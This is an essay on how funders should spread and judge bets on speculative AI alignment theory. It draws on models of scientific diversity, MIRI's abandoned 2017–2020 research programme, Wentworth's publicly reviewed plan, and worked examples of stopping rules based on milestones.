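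Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) simulates scientists choosing between two methods without knowing which works better. Each scientist uses whichever method looks better so far, then shares the results with some or all of the others. When everyone sees every result, an unlucky early run can make the whole community abandon the better method. Zollman's historical example is Palmer's misleading study of stomach ulcers. When each scientist sees fewer results, the community takes longer to agree but is more likely to choose correctly.

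The diversity has to be temporary, because a community that never moves towards the better method wastes much of its effort. Zollman found that poor communication and stubbornness could each preserve diversity for a useful length of time, but that together they could preserve it for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, such as when there are few scientists, experiments are small, and the methods differ little.

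Alignment theory is probably a hard problem of this kind, which is some reason to keep its research groups apart. That reason is weaker when nobody can test the groups' theories. The scientists in Zollman's simulations receive a result in every round, and the results eventually reveal the better method, but theorists who cannot test their main premise may never receive such a result. The simulations therefore support diversity more strongly among methods that researchers can test on current models. For theories that nobody can test, the funder has to decide in advance what would persuade it to move people.

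### Hundreds of people, hundreds of approaches

Some of MIRI's staff drew a similar conclusion after their own research disappointed them. One said that nobody knew which directions would work, so hundreds of people should try hundreds of approaches, and much of the field could then move to whichever produced the most. MIRI would consider it crazy not to fund anybody whose ideas offered any hope at all. Christiano is less pessimistic than MIRI, but he also thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

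MIRI also preferred to bet on research that would probably fail but would really help if it succeeded, rather than on research that was more likely to succeed but depended on optimistic assumptions. It thought nearly everyone working full-time on alignment was making such assumptions, for example that the first very powerful systems would be safe by default.

If MIRI is right, the field is less diverse than it looks. Suppose three programmes each have a 30% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 66%. If instead all three depend on one assumption that has a 40% chance of being true, and each has an independent 75% chance of success when it is, each programme still has a 30% chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 39%. Adding a fourth programme that depends on the same assumption raises this by about half a percentage point, while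 adding an independent programme with only a 10% chance of success raises it by six points. A programme that is unlikely to succeed can therefore be the best addition to a portfolio if it doesn't depend on the assumption the others share.

The main objection is that a weak bet uses up experienced people's time as well as money. New researchers need experienced people to guide them, and an experienced person who spends a year on a hopeless project cannot spend it on a better one. MIRI's own account supports this objection. MIRI was looking above all for people who could produce promising new ideas, and found that they were rare. It also lacked people who could lead a project without constant correction from Yudkowsky. Hundreds of approaches would need far more of both kinds of people.

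Weak bets can also damage the field's reputation. Dewey thought funders should use a research direction to attract people into AI safety only if it is among the most promising available, because talented newcomers may judge the whole field by the first example they see. A funder can reduce both problems by giving a small grant to an independent researcher who needs little supervision, and by saying openly that it expects the project to fail. The funder should not also use that project to recruit students.

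### How funders handle speculative theory now

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced a plan to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research, with most grants between $50,000 and $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marking Open Philanthropy's favourites and those for which it would set a high bar. The high bar applied to conceptual work on the risks from powerful AI and to entirely new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. But the favourites included estimating rare misbehaviour from a network's internal structure, which is close to ARC's work, and Open Philanthropy was also interested in theories of why models generalise as they do.

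Open Philanthropy set a high bar for moonshots, even though it also argued that many current methods would fail on superintelligent systems and that people would need a more principled theory of how AI behaves. It described its list of research areas as biased towards those its evaluators knew, rather than a ranking by importance. A funder that cannot tell a good moonshot from a bad one has a reason to fund few of them, even if it thinks the world needs one, so a high bar does not imply a low opinion of the whole subject.

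The largest change came in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, a nonprofit founded a month earlier to work on alignment. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called this "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The grant is four times the planned budget of the 2025 call. Resolution brought together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

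Resolution also gives a reason to back theory even when time is short. It is investing heavily in AI that can do research, and it thinks a principled theory will help it decide which of the AI's research is promising, since "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Proofs would make it easier to check huge amounts of AI-written work, but only where the theorems are about the right thing.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on the organisation's success in hiring and its need for computing power. These conditions prevent a new organisation from receiving more than it can use, but they don't directly test whether the theory is working. Resolution will also count evidence of why alignment is hard as a useful result. That is sensible, though nearly any serious effort will produce some such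 evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute took the portfolio approach in its Alignment Project, which makes grants to researchers around the world. The fund exceeds £27 million and covers varied subjects, including computational complexity and game theory. OpenAI provides £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that the company wants some research whose success does not depend on the methods AI developers now use, in case those methods stop working on more capable systems. The institute's alignment team ran the fund, but several of its researchers are now at Resolution, where they are leading one very large bet.

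The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) made a more concentrated bet with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched in 2024. ARIA gives its programme directors wide freedom to pursue their own theses. In this programme's approach, an AI system would have to come with a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a proof or similar guarantee that its actions meet that statement. The programme planned to try this on practical problems such as running electricity grids. That gives it a clearer target than deconfusion, but it can work only if people can write good enough models and safety requirements.

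| Funder and programme | Sum | How it spreads the bet | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | About $40 million | 21 research areas | A link to its concerns about misaligned AI, and a higher standard for conceptual work and moonshots |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | One organisation, with a small budget for funding others | Hiring success and a need for computing power, for the conditional part |
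| UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project | More than £27 million | Many projects in different disciplines | Alignment research from a wide range of fields |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several teams working on one thesis | Mathematical guarantees that people can apply to practical systems |

Other money is going into theory. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit whose founders include cryptographers, aims to define safety precisely and design systems with guarantees that people can analyse before the systems are used. Besides taking applications, Coefficient Giving looks for people to start new organisations. In September 2026 it was running *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders of ambitious AI safety initiatives.

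This makes it less certain that a particular theory will go unfunded. If the chance that nobody else would fund Programme A falls from 90% to 50%, its score falls from 0.054 to 0.030, below Programme B's 0.036, even on a view of timing like Erdil's. But funders should define "neglected" narrowly, because a large grant to Resolution does not support a theory that Resolution rejects, and a researcher with an unfashionable idea may still find no funder.

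Much of this money depends on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and linked it to two stock-market listings, one of which, Anthropic's, has since taken place. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter thought the chance was probably above 10%. Another wondered whether losing the funding would matter much, since money for safety might be worth far less if that happened.

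That may be true for urgent work on the next generation of models, but is probably false for slow theory. A crash would make it more likely that advanced AI is decades away. A programme that needs eight years would then have time to finish, but would lose its funding. A funder that values such a programme mainly in case AI is slow to arrive could pay for several years in advance, though the money would then be harder to withdraw if the research went badly.

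## Deciding when to stop, and what a failure shows

A funder who can withdraw money needs a way to decide when to do so, and researchers need to know when their time is better spent elsewhere. MIRI faced this decision in 2020, three years into the confidential programme whose goal it had described as deconfusion.

### MIRI's programme from 2017 to 2020

Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes a network's parameters in many small steps that each tend to reduce its errors. The method works on an enormous range of tasks, but people struggle to understand the networks it produces. MIRI wanted new foundations for optimisation (the search for whatever scores best on some measure) that would be as widely useful as gradient descent but much easier to understand and align. It was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or ease of use.

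The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell. MIRI thought this work could use good engineers as well as the unusual kind of mathematician it had needed before. At the end of 2017, it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years.

In 2018, MIRI pointed to several signs of promise, including new lines of inquiry, unexpected links between them, and Soares's solution to an older problem. Some staff hoped the work would eventually let them tackle every basic alignment problem. MIRI guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it, but wrote that its staff had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". It did not list those feats, so outsiders could not check in 2020 which of them it had achieved.

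By December 2019, MIRI (2019) had added eight research staff, and a ninth was about to join, bringing the team to 20. Soares reported that progress was steady but slower than expected, and said he felt less confused each week. For example, the researchers might notice that order theory, the mathematics of ranking things, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Soares was disappointed that this groundwork had taken so long, but expected exciting results "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to raise its annual budget from about $6 million to $6.8 million and hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

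MIRI had fallen short of its own expectations and planned to grow anyway. That would have been sensible if the work needed more people, but feeling less confused was weak evidence that the work was succeeding, since the parts of a mistaken theory can also come to fit together.

A year later, Soares wrote in a MIRI strategy update (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that he and Yudkowsky, its two leading supporters, both had too little hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that the institute was scaling the work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different experiments.

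MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. This was more than it had estimated, largely because it moved staff and took precautions during the pandemic. It had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other donors. These figures cover the whole organisation, and the update does not list a separate cost for the programme, which was MIRI's largest research effort.

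Soares still had some hope for the theory behind the research. But the work was going slowly, and MIRI thought that alignment researchers had a deadline, so trying to rescue the research would take time away from better plans.

### The case for secrecy and its price

From 2018, MIRI kept most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It thought researchers would progress faster if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas or justify their intuitions to a wide audience. It also thought the ideas, like Faraday's notebooks, would be more useful to others once someone had condensed them.

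MIRI also worried that its discoveries might help people build more capable AI. It could not tell in advance whether a discovery would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, which were MIRI's examples of a safe and a risky result. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that a user knows how large the rounding error could be. It is safe to publish because it doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory cannot classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to the development of machine learning. MIRI's researchers reported that this worry made them avoid whole areas of thought, and that they thought more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private.

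MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Other researchers would benefit less from its work and give it less feedback, and secrecy would also be a social and practical burden. MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, because there would be fewer chances to try working together. Donors would also find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. MIRI accepted these drawbacks partly because money had become less of a constraint.

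The effect on recruitment is hard to see in the hiring numbers, since MIRI nearly met its target. But most of its recruits came from its own workshops, and someone deciding whether to join had to rely more on personal contact than on published results.

The policy's cost in donations is a little clearer. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reports that the campaign raised $601,120 towards a goal of $1 million, compared with $947,000 in 2018 and $2.5 million in 2017. Several donors had said they disagreed with the policy or lacked the information to compare MIRI with other charities. However, cryptocurrency prices had also fallen since 2017, US tax law had changed, and nobody gave more than $100,000 this time. MIRI did not know how much each factor mattered.

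Most of MIRI's reasons were objections to publishing, and a funder can assess work without publishing it. Open Philanthropy had already reviewed logical induction in confidence in 2016. It could have paid one or two trusted readers to look at the new research each year and report only whether MIRI had reached its milestones. The researchers would have had to justify some of their intuitions to these readers, which they wanted to avoid, but a yearly conversation would have distracted them far less than writing for the public.

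### Why the failure did not refute the theory

Soares could not say whether the project failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was wrong. This is a common difficulty. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, because every prediction depends on several assumptions. If a sound theory, good execution and a manageable problem would together have produced success, a failure shows only that at least one was missing.

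A funder may learn little from such a failure. Suppose, for illustration, that the theory has a 20% chance of being sound, the team has a 60% chance of working well, and the problem has a 50% chance of being manageable in three years. If these are independent and success requires all three, the chance of success is 6%. After a failure, the probabilities become about 15%, 57% and 47%. They change little because the funder already expected a failure.

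Now suppose good records show that the team did work well. The probability that the theory is sound falls to about 11%. If the records also show that the problem was manageable, the theory must be wrong. Several kinds of record would help to separate the causes:

- A dated note on why the team abandoned each attempt. A counterexample to a central claim counts against the theory, while a program that nobody managed to finish may only show poor execution.
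- The team's results on a practice problem that someone else has already solved. If the team cannot solve it either, its failure on the real problem says less about the theory.
- Estimates of how long each part would take, next to the time it took. If every part worked but took three times as long as planned, the problem was probably harder than the team thought.
- A log of staff time and disruptions. MIRI moved most of its operations to rural areas in March 2020, for instance. Many of its researchers thought the move helped them, so the pandemic is not an obvious excuse, but outsiders cannot check.
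- A second team's attempt to use the same theory, if the funder can afford one.

MIRI may have kept some of these records privately, but they evidently did not settle the question for Soares. Outsiders had even less evidence. By contrast, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the measurements that led it to change direction, so other researchers could argue about what had gone wrong.

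The failure is also some evidence about MIRI's research taste. Its leaders wrote that losing hope in their own programme had not made them less pessimistic about other people's. This is consistent, since one method's failure doesn't make another more likely to work. But they had used the same judgement to conclude that their programme was promising and that the alternatives were hopeless, and they had been wrong at least about how fast the programme would go.

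A bet that fails can still have been a good one. In comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee giving a personal opinion called an earlier research push "absolutely the right bet", although it had produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may not be quite the same project. The employee also thought MIRI's staff were usually about right when they estimated a project's chance of working.

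An outsider could check both claims if MIRI had published the forecasts. One reader asked for similar information, including a list of recent outputs, what each project had cost, and which failures had been reasonable bets. The employee replied that MIRI wanted donors who would support a varied set of experiments without a full justification for each, and that other donors were right to give it less. This is honest, but donors who support MIRI on these terms are relying on its judgement without being able to measure it. The employee did offer two lessons, that projects needed a leader with a clear and ambitious vision, and that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large or vague ones.

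### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan but found no new research direction that its leaders wanted to make their main effort. In October 2023, it announced that it had turned towards public communication and that technical research was "no longer our top priority" (MIRI, 2023). It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and policymakers and the public had responded to warnings about extinction better than it expected. By the end of 2024, it was building new teams for this strategy and had just over two years of financial reserves (MIRI, 2024).

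Gretta Duleba, who used to manage MIRI's communications team, explains in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* (2026) that MIRI never stopped doing alignment research, but that this research is now a much smaller part of its work. In autumn 2026, MIRI's updates were mostly about policy and communication, including a memo on China's willingness to take part in governing AI.

MIRI had changed direction before. A reader of its June 2024 newsletter pointed out that MIRI's founders originally wanted to bring about superhuman AI, without concern for whether it would be friendly. An organisation that can change its goal has less reason to defend a failing programme. But MIRI's latest change depended on its forecasts of AI progress and new political opportunities as well as its research, so it is weak evidence about whether the theory behind the 2017 programme was wrong.

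### A plan reviewed in public

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions is also a long-term theoretical bet, but Wentworth has published the expectations behind it and reviewed them almost every year. In late 2021, *The Plan* set out how Wentworth hoped to clear up basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that learned human values. Wentworth thought this had a better than even chance of working in time, and expected advanced AI in perhaps 10 to 15 years.

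| What Wentworth expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Efficient algorithms for finding abstractions, ready to demonstrate by mid-2022 | Missed |
| About three years to work out the core concepts and five more to make them work in practice (a private estimate from 2021, published in 2022) | Natural latents were a real advance in 2023, but important concepts were still missing at the end of 2025 |
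| A field that agrees on its main questions and tools within about five years of 2021 | Wentworth had largely given up on this by the end of 2024 |
| A 40% chance, stated in 2022, that the field would converge on decoding the internal language of neural networks within one to two years | The wider agreement this was meant to bring had not arrived by the end of 2024 |
| A better than even chance of success | Below 50% by the end of 2024 |

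Wentworth's first review, the 2022 update to *The Plan*, acknowledged mixed results from the algorithms. Wentworth and another researcher had tried to find natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, but this "basically did not work". A more limited attempt on an image-generating network went well. Theory had progressed faster than expected and practical use slightly slower. Wentworth called this a potential sign that the theory was losing touch with reality, though the gap was still too small to cause much worry.

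It looked more worrying two years later. Wentworth and Lorell had spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that let people change the things they recognise in a picture, such as the position of someone's head. The editor did not work very well. Worse, the attempt taught them little about the theory, and they came to regard it as a serious mistake. A few weeks of work on fluid flow had also produced nothing notable.

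Wentworth has kept the overall plan. The fullest version, *The Plan* (2023), describes the hope for a "grand theorem" about how structures inside a brain or a trained network come to match natural abstractions in the world. Wentworth's 2025 update calls natural latents a major foothold and the search for the next one "wide open". One reader replied that Wentworth did not seem to be making much progress relative to those stated beliefs, and was trying to reach a general theory from too few examples. The reader could make the first criticism only because Wentworth had published the expectations.

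Wentworth chooses to work on problems that many plans would have to solve. When Wentworth became less certain in 2022 that an AI should aim directly at human values, the daily research did not change. This approach protects the work from changes of plan, but it also lets someone abandon one plan after another without ever finding a reason to stop the research.

The 2021 version did include one condition for changing course. If advanced AI was only 18 to 24 months away, Wentworth thought it would be time to put something together from whatever people understood by then. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so anyone who accepts its forecasts should ask whether that time has come.

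Wentworth's natural abstractions programme is public, but Duleba, who began working on it with Wentworth in January 2026, found that Wentworth had never properly written down or explained much of the thinking behind it. A few hours of conversation gave Duleba about a week's worth of material to study. A funder might therefore know exactly which expectations Wentworth had missed but not know enough to judge why.

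### How much a missed milestone should count

Wentworth's updates show which expectations failed, but not how many failures would justify stopping the programme. A funder can work this out in advance by estimating how likely the programme would be to reach each milestone if it were sound and if it were not.

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose a funder gives a programme a 20% chance of being sound. A sound programme would reach its first milestone 50% of the time, and an unsound one 10% of the time. If the team misses the milestone, the probability that the programme is sound becomes:

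(0.20 × 0.50) / (0.20 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 12%

A second miss with the same probabilities lowers the chance that the programme is sound to about 7%. If the team had reached the first milestone instead, the chance would have risen to about 56%. A miss changes this chance less than a success does here because even a sound programme misses half the time.

The second miss has this effect only if nothing links it to the first except whether the programme is sound. If the team missed both milestones because the same engineer left, the funder learns very little from the second miss. The two milestones should therefore test different parts of the work.

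The milestone must also be one that an unsound programme would usually miss. Suppose the researchers promise only to feel less confused after a year. If 90% of sound programmes and 80% of unsound ones would manage this, success would raise the probability that the programme is sound from 20% to just 22%.

The funder needs a threshold to turn these figures into a decision. If continuing would cost $6 million and a sound programme would produce work worth $60 million on average, the threshold is 10%. The funder should then continue after one miss, at 12%, and stop after two, at 7%. If the work would be worth $120 million, the threshold would be 5% and the funder should continue even after two misses. People who want to keep going will be tempted to raise their estimate of the value after a miss, so they should write that estimate down beforehand.

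### Neural networks and the danger of stopping too early

A rule such as stopping after two missed milestones can also end a programme that deserved more time. Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated an early neural network in 1958, but a funder who followed that rule would probably have given up during the slow years after Minsky and Papert's criticism.

In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how networks with several layers could learn useful features by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. By the late 1990s, banks were using a neural network to read millions of cheques a day. Many researchers still preferred other methods. In 2004, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR began supporting a small group led by Hinton. In 2012, Hinton and two students won a leading image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%,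 compared with about 26% for the next best team.

People with good technical judgement misread the evidence on deep learning for a long time. In the comments on the 2022 update, Wentworth recalls telling a professor around 2014 or 2015 that deep learning looked like another wave of hype. According to a book review quoted in the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, Yudkowsky was also sceptical of neural networks for years, and the reviewer credits him with admitting the mistake.

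But the researchers who persisted kept producing results that anyone could check, even while their work was unpopular. With hindsight, one of the main obstacles was a shortage of data and computing power, and both were becoming cheaper. A programme that keeps reaching its milestones with little support has a stronger case for continuing than a well-funded one that keeps missing them. Persistence alone proves little, because some researchers have also worked on cold fusion since 1989 without producing a reliable result.

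A funder can limit the harm from stopping too early by keeping one or two people on the idea after closing the main programme. In the illustrative example, one success after two misses would raise the probability from 7% to about 28%, higher than when the programme began. That would be a good reason to restart the programme.

### Stopping conditions to write before the work starts

The researchers and the funder should fill in the probabilities separately and then compare them. If they disagree about what missing the milestone would mean, they can choose a better one before anyone has a result to defend. The examples below are for an imaginary programme that tries to predict the behaviour of neural networks from their internal structure.

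| What to write down | Example |
|---|---|
| The main premise, and how likely it is to be true | The theory describes how trained networks form goals: 20% |
| A milestone, with a date and a judge | Within 18 months, correctly predict the behaviour of 16 out of 20 networks that the team has never seen, as judged by an outside engineer |
| The chance of reaching the milestone if the premise is true, and if it is false | 50% and 10% |
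| A second milestone that could fail for a different reason | Within three years, another team uses the theory to fix a fault in a network |
| What would count against the theory, the execution or the schedule | A counterexample to the main theorem; unfinished software; correct results that arrive late |
| What each result will lead to | Expand after a success, continue at the same size after one miss, and close the main programme after two |
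| Events that require an early review | Another team solves the problem, or advanced AI appears to be less than two years away |
| Who makes the decision, and what they can see | The funder, advised by a reviewer who has no job at stake and can read confidential results |
| How people may change these conditions | Only before the milestone is due, with a written reason and a copy of the old version |
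| What will continue after a stop | Three months' pay for writing up the results, including the failures, and one researcher for two years |
| What would restart the programme | The remaining researcher reaches the first milestone, or computing costs fall enough to remove a known obstacle |
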